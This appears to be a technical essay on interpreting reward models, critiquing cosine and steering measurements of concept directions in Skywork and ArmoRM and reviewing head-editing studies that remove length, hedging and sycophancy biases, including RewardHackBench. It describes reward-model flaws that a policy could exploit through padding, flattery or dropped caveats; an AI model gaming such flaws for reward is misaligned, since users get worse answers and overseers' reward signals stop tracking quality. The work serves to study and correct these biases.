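That standard is too easy to beat, because concept directions come from activations, and activations don't vary equally in every direction. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's learned feature directions are spread unevenly, with the variances along their main axes falling off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. Individual coordinates can also be disproportionately large. In one layer of the small language model TinyLlama-1.1B, Lei measured a coordinate with an amplitude of 0.26 in a vector of length 1, which is about 7% of the squared length.

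To see how unevenness affects the cosine, take the activation differences from n contrast pairs and give each a random sign, as if someone had shuffled the labels "verbose" and "concise". Average them and compute the cosine with w. Let s² be the mean squared component of the differences along w, and let S² be their mean squared length. The average has a typical squared component of s²/n along w and a typical squared length of S²/n. The cosine then has a standard deviation of roughly

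√(s²/S²),

which is the square root of the share of variation that lies along w. If the differences spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the share is 1/4,096 and the formula gives 0.016 again. If 1% of the variation lies along w, the standard deviation is 0.1, and if 5% does, it is 0.22. A cosine of 0.3 would then be unremarkable.

Collecting more data doesn't make this chance cosine smaller, because the number of pairs cancels out. There is some reason to expect w to have more than an even share of the variation in a trained reward model, since training pushes the preferred and rejected answers apart along w. How much more has to be measured, and it probably differs between models and sets of pairs.

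Kim and colleagues warned about a version of this problem, noting that even a random set of pictures yields a concept activation vector. To guard against it, they repeated the training many times, typically 500, with a new set of random counterexamples each time, and kept a concept only if its results differed consistently from an even split. The equivalent test for a difference of means takes little compute because it requires no new forward passes. The researcher randomly flips the signs of the stored differences, recomputes the direction, records its cosine with w, and repeats this about a thousand times. The cosine from the correct labels should lie well outside the resulting spread.

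Park and colleagues ran a related check on concepts in a language model. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, computed the concept direction from the remaining pairs, and projected the omitted pair onto it. They compared these projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. The omitted pairs lined up with the direction much better than random pairs did for 26 of the 27 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part. This checks whether a concept's word pairs share a direction, which a cosine with w doesn't test.

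Beating shuffled labels shows that some difference between the two sides of the pairs is related to the score. It doesn't show that this difference is verbosity, because shuffling removes every consistent difference between the two sides, including thoroughness.

### Rescaling the coordinates

Even a cosine that clearly beats chance depends on the units of the coordinates. In the earlier example, after normalisation, w = (3, 4, 0) and the concept moves only the first coordinate, so the cosine between w and the concept direction (1, 0, 0) is 0.6. If we double the first gain in the normalisation and halve the first entry of w, the two changes cancel and every response keeps the same score, but the cosine falls to 0.35. If we instead divide the first gain by 10 and multiply the first entry of w by 10, the scores still don't change, but the cosine rises to 0.99.

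The slope per unit also changes, from 3 to 1.5 in the first case and to 30 in the second, because one unit along the coordinate now represents a different amount of the concept. The average score gap between verbose and concise answers, w·(m₊ − m₋), stays the same in both cases. This makes it more robust than the slope, but it is in reward units and harder to compare between models.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the problem to how activation differences and readout weights change when the activations are recoded. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A, an activation difference v becomes Av, and the readout weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep w·v the same. But the cosine between them is preserved only by rotations and uniform changes of scale. The paper proves that no rule can convert readout weights into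 activation differences consistently under all recodings, so a cosine between the two always relies on a choice of inner product, the formula that defines lengths and angles.

They also consider the objection that training produces one particular network with one set of coordinates, so its cosines are facts about that network. They accept this but argue that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim has to show that the cosine is stable across random seeds and training runs.

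For reward models, measuring before the final normalisation removes some of the arbitrariness. The gains don't affect the stream at that point, and the vector γ⊙w in the gradient doesn't depend on how training split each product between the gain and the weight. RMSNorm also uses Euclidean length, so stretching one coordinate of the stream would change ρ and therefore the scores. These are decent reasons to prefer the cosine between γ⊙w and a direction taken from the stream before normalisation, but angles in the stream may still not match people's sense of which concepts are related.

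### Choosing an inner product

Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which makes independent concepts perpendicular, is an attempt to find angles that do match. A word's language, for example, can vary independently of whether the word refers to a man or a woman. To find such an inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one such concept tells you little about the other. This narrows down the possible inner products but leaves one free number per dimension. They admit that they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

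⟨a, c⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹c,

where C is the covariance matrix of the model's output word vectors. If someone recodes the word vectors, C changes too, and the two changes cancel. In the language model Llama-2-7B, most pairs of their 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly sensible, such as groups of verb forms and pairs of languages.

Golechha and colleagues object that this result is close to automatic. Using this inner product is equivalent to multiplying every word vector by the inverse square root of C and then taking an ordinary dot product. The multiplication, known as whitening, equalises the variance in all directions, and in a high-dimensional space it leaves most vectors nearly perpendicular. They found the same pattern for made-up categories of unrelated objects, and even for random, untrained word vectors, using code from follow-up work on Park and colleagues'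 method. Joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. I think the objection shows that near-perpendicularity isn't evidence that the inner product is the right one, but the inner product still doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

A reward model has no output word vectors, so the natural substitute for C is the covariance Σ of the activations. With δ = m₊ − m₋, the whitened cosine is

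(w·δ) / (√(wᵀΣw) × √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

The whitened cosine doesn't change under any invertible linear recoding. It is the head's separation of verbose and concise answers as a fraction of the best separation any linear readout could achieve. The head's separation is w·δ / √(wᵀΣw), the average score gap between the two groups in standard deviations of the score. The best possible separation, also in standard deviations, is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

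In the earlier two-coordinate example, using the covariance within each group, the head w = (1, 2) has a whitened cosine of 1 because it is the best possible verbosity detector. Its ordinary cosine was 0.45. The head w = (2, −1) has a whitened cosine of 0.56 and an ordinary cosine of 0.89, so the two measures can rank heads in opposite orders.

The whitened cosine is harder to estimate. Inverting Σ for 4,096 coordinates requires more than 4,096 activations, and in practice many more, because errors in the directions with the least variance have the largest effect on the inverse. The result also depends on the responses used to compute Σ. The ordinary cosine needs only w and v, which is probably why researchers report it.

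## Cosine and steering measurements on Skywork and ArmoRM

In April 2026, Nadaf measured cosines and steering slopes for the same concepts in two open reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an ordinary reward head with one weight vector. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B rates a response on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, and combines the ratings in proportions that depend on the prompt.

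The experiment covered the six concepts in Nadaf's library: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. For each one, Nadaf computed a difference of means from contrast pairs, by default at the last layer and the last token, and took its cosine with w. For steering, the library adds α units of the direction to the last token's residual stream, with α set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and records the new score at each value. "Causal slope" is Nadaf's term for the slope of a line fitted to the score changes.

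The table gives all the results. The ratios are not in Nadaf's paper, but they follow from the published figures.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Skywork slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | ArmoRM slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 0.099 |
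| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 0.079 |

On Skywork, the score changes fell on nearly perfect straight lines. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction, at least locally. Nadaf also describes the reward signal as containing "a near-pure linear copy" of the agreement direction. ArmoRM's slopes were about 1% as large and its cosines were also much smaller, so Nadaf concludes that its reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept direction.

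Neither conclusion follows from these figures.

### Skywork's slopes repeat its cosines

For a linear head, the slope is the cosine multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. Skywork's ratios of slope to cosine are all within 3% of 2.90, so every slope could have been predicted to within 3% from the six cosines and that constant, without steering the model. The remaining variation is too large to come from rounding in the published figures. It may come from the final normalisation, because Nadaf takes w from the head's weights alone, while the steered vector also passes through the normalisation's gains.

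The straight lines are equally uninformative about the concepts. Nadaf added small doses of the directions after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the head remain, so a random direction would also have produced a nearly straight line. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's cosine would typically be about 0.016 and its slope about 0.05. The agreement direction differs from a random one in how steep its line is, which the cosine already shows.

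A cosine of 0.340 also doesn't fit the description of w as a near-pure copy of the agreement direction. About 12% (0.340²) of w's squared length lies along that direction, and the other 88% is perpendicular to it. A fairer description is that the head gives the agreement direction substantial weight, along with many other things.

Nadaf's library also computes a "hacking-risk" score for each concept from its alignment and the size of its effect, which counts the same measurement twice when the head is a single vector. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the slopes are causal evidence. The results table labels them causal, but the limitations section lists concept alignment as observational and only activation patching, which swaps activations between two responses, as causal.

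### How ArmoRM computes a score

ArmoRM's results are harder to interpret because its head is more complicated. Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed it so that people could see why a response scored well (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). They started with a reward model based on Llama 3 8B that had already been trained on preference pairs in the usual way. They froze everything except the head, then built a new head in three steps.

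1. They fitted 19 weight vectors by linear regression, one for each objective. Each vector predicts a rating from the final hidden state h. The ratings came from eight datasets, and some objectives are near-duplicates, such as two kinds of helpfulness judged by different raters. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1.
2. They corrected for length. Most of the objectives were strongly correlated with the verbosity objective, so from each objective's score rᵢ they subtracted a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score. They chose λᵢ to make the rank correlation between the adjusted score and verbosity zero on a reference dataset.
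3. They trained a gate, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. On a prompt that invites dangerous answers, for example, the gate can give more weight to safety than it would on a maths problem.

The final score is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbose),

where gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight on objective i for prompt x. Each rᵢ is a dot product of h with a fixed vector Wᵢ, so we can collect the terms and write

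R = w(x)·h, where w(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x)Wᵢ.

The coefficients cᵢ(x) combine the gate's weights with the length correction, so for any one prompt ArmoRM has an ordinary linear head. Steering the last token of the response doesn't affect the gate, which takes its input from an earlier token. ArmoRM's score must therefore also change almost linearly with small steering doses. For each prompt, a single direction, w(x), determines the score. ArmoRM differs in that this direction changes from prompt to prompt.

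### The average of 19 rows

Nadaf needed one vector to compare the concepts with, and used the plain average of the 19 weight vectors. Nadaf acknowledges that this is an approximation and that no single direction can represent the gate, but still reports the cosines with the average next to Skywork's, as if they measured the same thing.

The average differs from any direction that ArmoRM uses in two ways. It gives each objective a coefficient of 1/19, or 0.053, regardless of the prompt, and it leaves out the length correction. On the released model's page, Wang and colleagues list the largest coefficients for a request for synonyms of "beautiful" as 0.199 for code complexity, although the prompt doesn't involve code, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. So ArmoRM subtracts points for verbosity on this prompt, while the average adds them.

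If the 19 vectors were perpendicular and equally long, and the gate put all its weight on one objective, the average would have a cosine of 1/√19, or 0.23, with the direction that determines the score. Even a concept direction that matched that direction perfectly would then have a cosine of only 0.23 in Nadaf's table. ArmoRM's real weight vectors probably overlap, since many of the objectives are similar, and the gate usually spreads its weight, so averaging may lower the cosine less than this. But a low cosine with the average is still weak evidence that a concept has little to do with ArmoRM's reward.

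The ratios in the table suggest that the average is a poor substitute for the direction that sets ArmoRM's score. If the two were close, similar cosines would come with similar slopes. The ratios are almost constant on Skywork, but on ArmoRM the largest is more than twice the smallest. For example, agreement and hedging have similar cosines on ArmoRM (0.074 and 0.080), but hedging has nearly double the slope.

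Rounding could explain some of this. Nadaf ran both models in bfloat16, which stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.004. ArmoRM's helpfulness score in the synonyms example works out to 0.656, which is in that range. One unit of steering changes ArmoRM's final score by only 0.003 to 0.008, so rounding in the individual objectives could distort the fitted slopes. Repeating the runs in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether it does.

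A better measurement would compute w(x) for each prompt and take its cosine with the concept direction. Wang and colleagues' example code for the model already calculates the coefficients. ArmoRM could also be compared with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the single-score reward model it was built from. The two should have the same hidden states, because the network below the head stayed frozen. The same contrast pairs would then give the same concept directions in both, so any difference in alignment would have to come from the head. Nadaf lists FsfairX among the models that the library fully supports.

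### ArmoRM's smaller units

The claim that ArmoRM responds at about 1% of Skywork's magnitude compares scores in different units. ArmoRM was trained to predict ratings between 0 and 1, so its scores lie close together. Skywork was trained on preference pairs, where a gap of several points corresponds to a confident choice.

Nadaf's other results make it possible to correct for this. The paper reports the average size of the gap between preferred and rejected responses on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Skywork's gaps were 6.4 for helpfulness, 9.4 for safety, 4.5 for correctness and 5.2 for verbosity. ArmoRM's were 0.08, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.05. Averaging over the four categories, and over the absolute slopes of the six concepts, gives this comparison:

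| | Skywork | ArmoRM | ArmoRM ÷ Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference gap | 6.4 | 0.063 | 1% |
| Average size of slope | 0.84 | 0.0052 | 0.6% |
| Slope as a share of the gap | 13% | 8% | 63% |

Relative to the gaps between real answers, ArmoRM's response to steering is roughly 60% of Skywork's. Despite its small gaps, ArmoRM ranked Nadaf's diagnostic pairs about as accurately as Skywork, with 94.2% correct against 93.5%.

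The training of ArmoRM's gate suggests a similar conversion. To turn score gaps into probabilities, Wang and colleagues multiplied the gaps by a scaling factor, which they initially set to 100. At that value, ArmoRM's average gap becomes 6.3, almost the same as Skywork's. Adding one unit of a typical concept direction to one of two tied responses would give that response a 63% chance of winning under ArmoRM and a 70% chance under Skywork. These figures are approximate because training could have changed the factor.

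The 60% figure is rough for other reasons too. Nadaf labels the gaps as in each model's native reward units, but the tool that computes them projects the residual stream onto w without the final normalisation, at least for intermediate layers. If the published gaps also skip that step, they aren't quite in the same units as the steering slopes, and ArmoRM's gaps come from the average of the 19 vectors instead of its actual score. The mismatch would partly cancel in the comparison because both models belong to the Llama 3 family. The figure also depends heavily on how the two models' reward scales are compared. In Nadaf's patching experiments, which used one pair per category, ArmoRM's effects were about 300 times smaller than Skywork's. Dividing by 300 instead of 100 would make ArmoRM the more responsive model.

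Dose size poses a similar problem, because one unit may be a much larger step for one model than for the other. The library records the distance between the two sides of the contrast pairs, which would help correct for this, but the paper doesn't report it.

Cosines have no units, so none of this explains why ArmoRM's are smaller. Their average magnitude is 0.066, less than a quarter of Skywork's 0.291. The averaged reference direction may account for much of the difference.

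### Are these six different concepts?

Skywork's six cosines all lie between 0.245 and 0.340. It would be surprising if six unrelated properties of a response had such similar relationships to reward. The results for confidence and hedging are especially odd. Hedged answers are usually less confident, yet both directions have positive cosines with w, and adding either one raises the score.

This doesn't prove that the two directions are the same. Their cosines to w are 0.261 and 0.245, so the cosine between them could be as low as −0.87, which would make them nearly opposite except for a shared component that the head rewards. The contrast pairs could have created that component. Perhaps the confident examples were clear where their counterparts were vague, and the hedged examples were careful where their counterparts overclaimed. In both cases, the example with the concept would be the better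 answer.

Something like this could produce Skywork's whole column. Suppose a general "good answer" direction has a cosine of 0.36 with w and 0.8 with each of the six concept directions. If the rest of each concept direction were perpendicular to w, each concept would still have a cosine of 0.29 with w, which is the average in the table. Agreement, verbosity and the other concepts would then have no effect of their own on the score.

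Nadaf reports the cosines between directions for four broad categories (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), but not those between the six concept directions. The library computes each category's direction by subtracting rejected responses from preferred ones. The cosines range from 0.534 to 0.917 on Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 on ArmoRM. Nadaf interprets this as a lack of conflict between the categories. It may also mean that the four directions largely measure the same thing, because any general difference between good and bad answers contributes to all of them.

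The categories probably share other features of good answers besides a component along w, perhaps including style. If two directions share only a component along w, their cosine equals the product of their cosines with w. A product of 0.534 would require about 0.73 each, more than double the highest value for any of the six concepts.

A researcher could check for this with the existing activations, starting by computing the 15 pairwise cosines between the six concept directions. If those are high, the researcher could estimate a general quality direction from separate preference pairs, remove it from each concept direction, and measure the cosines with w again. The labels would be more believable if agreement kept a cosine near 0.3 while the cosines for confidence and hedging moved apart.

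### Behavioural probes with the opposite sign

The library also has a simpler test that doesn't involve directions. It scores pairs of responses that are meant to differ only in one feature that might bias the reward model, and checks which response scores higher. In the length pairs, both responses have the same content, but one is three or four times as long. The confidence pairs compare an authoritative tone with a hedged one. In the sycophancy pairs, one response flatters the user and agrees with a false claim, while the other corrects it.

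Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's d, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means the model scores the biased version higher on average. The table lists these values next to the cosines of the closest concept.

| Probe | Number of pairs | Skywork d | ArmoRM d | Closest concept | Skywork cosine | ArmoRM cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
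| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 | Verbosity | +0.323 | −0.052 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 | Confidence | +0.261 | +0.062 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 | Agreement | +0.340 | +0.074 |

On Skywork, all three probes have the opposite sign to the cosine. The model gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic answers, but adding the verbosity, confidence or agreement direction raised the score.

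Both measurements depend on how the model scores a set of example answers, so the mismatch is not a conflict between the model's internal representation and its behaviour. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, a positive cosine means that the examples with the concept scored higher on average than those without it. Skywork therefore apparently preferred the verbose answers in the pairs that produced the direction but the shorter answers in the length probe, so "verbosity" means something different in the two sets of pairs.

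Nadaf discusses the conflict for agreement and suggests, plausibly, that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. A similar explanation for verbosity would be that the extraction pairs added useful detail, while the probe added only words. But then the direction in the main table would mostly represent detail, and a developer who removed it to stop padding could make the reward model worse. This kind of explanation is harder to believe for confidence, because the hedging direction, which the probe results support, also has a positive cosine.

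The probes themselves are too small to settle the matter. With two pairs, d depends mostly on how similar the two score differences happen to be. Penalties of 1.0 and 1.3 points give a d of −5.4, while penalties of 2 and 10 points give −1.1, even though the second model dislikes the biased answers far more. A t-test on Skywork's length or confidence result would give a p-value of about 0.2 or higher. Nadaf is open about this, describes the default probes as diagnostic and not statistical, and recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias. (The paper also has a formatting probe with two pairs, which Skywork penalised and ArmoRM rewarded, and a repetition probe whose single pair gives a meaningless infinite value.)

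In more systematic measurements, Fein and colleagues found that problems with sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in the five high-quality reward models they tested. These results are a better guide to the sign than Nadaf's probes, and are a reason to doubt the strong penalties Nadaf found.

### What a stronger version would include

A few additions would make the experiment much more informative, and most require little computing.

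The experiment doesn't compare the straight lines with results from steering along random directions, or the cosines with those of directions computed from shuffled labels. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, even ArmoRM's smallest cosine, 0.047, would be three standard deviations from zero, and Skywork's smallest would be more than 15. But if 5% of the variation between paired responses lay along w, Skywork's hedging result would be unremarkable. The shuffled-label baseline is needed to tell which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

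Nadaf doesn't report how many pairs each concept direction comes from, how many responses went into each slope, or any margins of error. Held-out pairs would test whether the directions represent the concepts they are named after. If the verbosity direction represents verbosity, new verbose and concise answers written by a different method should differ along it. Pairs in which one answer adds only detail, or only padding, would show which of the two the direction tracks.

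Larger steering strengths would show where the reward stops changing linearly, but at the last layer any nonlinearity would mostly reflect the normalisation. Adding the directions at earlier layers is a better test of whether the model uses them. The library lets users choose the layer, but the published results cover only the default layer.

In June 2026, Nadaf's page for the library on the Python Package Index offered version 1.0.0, the same version as in the paper. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the concept experiment. Nadaf proposes repeating it on a series of Skywork models built on Gemma 2, and expects concepts to align more closely with w in larger models. That comparison would need a separate chance baseline for each model, because the number of dimensions and the spread of activations would change with model size.

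## Removing a concept direction at the reward head

Steering at the head adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher. Removing a direction can change the ranking because some answers lie further along that direction than others. Fein and colleagues corrected biases such as length by deleting a direction from the final hidden state. *HARVE* deletes directions from the head's weights instead, which has the same effect when the head is linear.

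### Two descriptions of one edit

Null-space projection with strength α replaces h with

h′ = h − α(v·h)v,

so α = 1 deletes the whole component along v. The new score is

w·h′ + b = w·h − α(w·v)(v·h) + b = (w − α(w·v)v)·h + b.

The last expression is the score that a head with weights w′ = w − α(w·v)v would give the original h. HARVE's edited head uses these weights. The proof extends to several directions. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the space they span. P is symmetric, so w·(h − αPh) = (w − αPw)·h. Editing the weights gives the same scores as editing h, but is more convenient because a developer does it only once.

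At full strength, each score changes by −(w·v)(v·h). The factor w·v is the steering slope, and v·h differs between responses. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), answer A = (2, 1, 0) scored 10 and answer B = (1, 1.5, 0) scored 9. Removing v lowers A's score to 4 and B's to 6, so the predicted chance of A being preferred to B falls from 73% to 12%.

Part of the result is still automatic. The edited head's slope along v is w′·v = (1 − α)(w·v), which is zero at full strength (α = 1). If v comes from the difference of means δ over a set of pairs, then w′·δ = (1 − α)(w·δ), so full removal makes the average score gap on those pairs exactly zero. This holds for any model and any labels, including random ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that when a correction subtracts a feature from the reward, the feature's measured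 influence drops to zero by construction on the data used to fit the correction.

Evidence therefore has to come from new pairs, where success isn't guaranteed. Removing a random direction would usually fail, because it is nearly perpendicular to both w and A − B, the difference between two answers. In 4,096 dimensions, removing it would change the answers' score gap by only about ‖w‖‖A − B‖/4,096.

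### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and the older DeBERTa model. To test for length bias, they measured how often each model scored a correct maths answer above an incorrect one, both when the correct answer was concise and when it was rewritten with padding. Without a length bias, the two rates would be equal.

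| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

Removing the direction closed most of the gap in four models and about a quarter of it in Skywork-Llama-8B. The test problems were new, so this is evidence that padding shifts the activations in a similar way across problems. DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers seems to have come entirely from length, since its accuracy was close to chance on concise answers and removal lowered its accuracy on verbose ones to about the same level.

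Removing the direction also worked outside maths. On RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the four newer models the correlation rose, from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI's model and by less than 0.04 for the others. Fein and colleagues expected this, because these models had penalised long maths answers and removing that penalty raises the scores of long answers. But the four models' scores already rose with length on RewardBench 2, perhaps because better answers there tend to be longer. A zero correlation with length is therefore not a sensible target for every model.

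Putting the stock hedging phrase from the extraction pairs in front of correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing the concept direction brought this penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Since every pair used nearly the same phrase, an average near zero isn't surprising. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 98% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 94% of the time on questions it ranked incorrectly. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%, averaged over four datasets. Removing the direction doesn't mathematically guarantee that gap. The hedging penalty had apparently been hiding a sensible tendency to favor directness when the model ranked the question correctly.

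To check whether the direction detects only that phrase, Fein and colleagues collected 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons in which the edit changed the winner. They asked GPT-5.1 to rate the uncertainty in each response from 1 to 10. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The difference is modest but suggests that the direction captures more than the phrase.

The "uncertainty" direction may capture much more than uncertainty. Removing it from one Skywork model cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 by about three-quarters, from 20.2 points to 5.2, so the direction probably overlaps with whatever generally separates good answers from bad ones. However, no Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 percentage points when the direction was removed.

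### Removing too much

Another experiment shows why the strength of the edit matters. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label got the highest score. They then computed the rank correlation between that label and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A well-calibrated reward model would give "high" the top score when it had ranked the correct answer first. The edit removed the directions for the three labels.

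| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models. There, the directions apparently carried useful information about correctness as well as a general preference for confident labels. At α = 1.5, the head's sensitivity to each direction is −0.5 times the original, so a model that once favored "high" regardless of the answer might now favor "low" instead, which would be just as uninformative.

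### Effects on general accuracy and answer selection

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and so did removing the length, position, uncertainty and confidence directions together. A statistical test confirmed that the loss was smaller than 5 percentage points. Fein and colleagues chose that margin to match the spread among the top-ranked models, which makes it generous. Removing the length direction lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model by 1.9 points. DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose because it started at 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four responses.

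Best-of-N selection is a more practical test. For 512 open-ended prompts, each reward model chose among 64 sampled answers before and after a separately extracted length direction was removed at its reward head. The average size of the correlation between length and score within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Under a judge that adjusts for length, the edited model's choices had win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% for four of the five models, but 46.2% for AllenAI's model.

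On grade-school maths, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their scores barely correlated with length on these sampled answers, even though all four had penalised the padded rewrites. A bias can therefore be large on purpose-built pairs but have little effect on how a reward model scores the answers a language model produces.

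### Why sycophancy resisted removal

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. On questions that each model got right without a suggestion, a wrong suggestion led it to score that answer highest 24% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 58% for AllenAI's model and 63% for DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues then removed a direction that separates agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing. Averaged equally over five models and four datasets, the rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell only from 44% to 38%. For AllenAI's model on maths, it rose from 76% to 89%. On questions the models got wrong without help, the rate of accepting correct suggestions fell from 51% to 27%. They conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals, so a linear edit can't remove the harmful part alone.

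The loss of helpful agreement is weak evidence for this conclusion. If the score were simply a bonus for agreement plus a bonus for correctness, removing the agreement bonus would stop the model from accepting suggestions it could recognise as wrong. It would also stop users' correct suggestions from helping on questions the model gets wrong, because only the agreement bonus could have ranked the right answer first. Any successful removal of agreement would lose this help, however simply the model represents agreement.

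The models still accepted 38% of the wrong suggestions, which is harder to explain. The extracted direction may have been poor. Or earlier layers may use the user's suggestion as evidence, so that the final layer represents the suggested answer as correct. The head would then reward apparent correctness, and removing the agreement direction at that point would be too late to prevent this.

### Low- and high-complexity biases

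Fein and colleagues use these results to sort biases into two groups. Low-complexity biases (length, uncertainty and position) are those a linear edit can correct. High-complexity biases (sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles) are entangled with context or useful signals. Fein and colleagues say the categories describe what a linear fix repairs, not geometry. The phrase in the paper's abstract, "tractable or resistant to linear intervention", therefore fits the categories better than the conference version's abstract, which sorts failures "by complexity".

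The split is rough even as a practical guide. DeBERTa's accuracy on multiple-choice maths varied with the position of the correct answer, and removing position directions cut the standard deviation from 27.7 points to 4.3. The same edit did nothing for Skywork-Llama-8B. For writing style, Fein and colleagues report correlations between rewards and each language model's typical text, with an average absolute value of about 0.1, but no results from removing a style direction.

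In an appendix, they looked for evidence that the split also reflects how the models represent these biases. They trained a linear classifier on the activations, removed its direction from them, trained a new classifier on what was left, and compared the two classifiers' AUCs. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. If a single direction held all the information, the second classifier's AUC would be about 0.5.

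| Bias | First AUC, range over models | Second AUC, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The table doesn't separate the categories cleanly, though Fein and colleagues see it as independent support for them. Writing style, much like position, has a moderate first AUC and a second one close to chance. The sycophancy row measures something different from the others because its classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a correct one. A low AUC there means that the two kinds of agreement look alike, as one would expect if the model represented agreement along a single direction.

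The test also removes the direction of the classifier's weights rather than the difference of means. In the earlier two-coordinate example, verbosity shifts the average activation along the first coordinate only, while the best classifier points along (1, 2), so removing the classifier's direction leaves most of the shift in place. With Gaussian activations, the AUC would fall only from nearly 1.00 to 0.97, while removing the difference of means would lower it to 0.5. The AUC of 0.77 that remains for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B therefore doesn't establish Fein and colleagues' suggestion that the model encodes length along several directions.

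### HARVE reverses the head's sensitivity

*HARVE* tests head editing on subtler flaws. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of sound and flawed answers in 13 categories. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini inserted the flaws, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following. Across eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, the sound answer scored higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but the rate was much lower in some categories. When the flawed answer dropped necessary caveats, the sound answer scored higher only 21% of the time under GRM-Llama-3.2.

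The researchers edited each model's reward head along all of its fooled-pair directions at once, with one direction for each of the three or four legal categories the model handled worst. They report an average accuracy gain of 21.1 percentage points in the targeted categories, although the figures in their results table average 24.0. Accuracy in the remaining categories rose slightly on average but fell slightly for three models. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preference data, did less well for every model.

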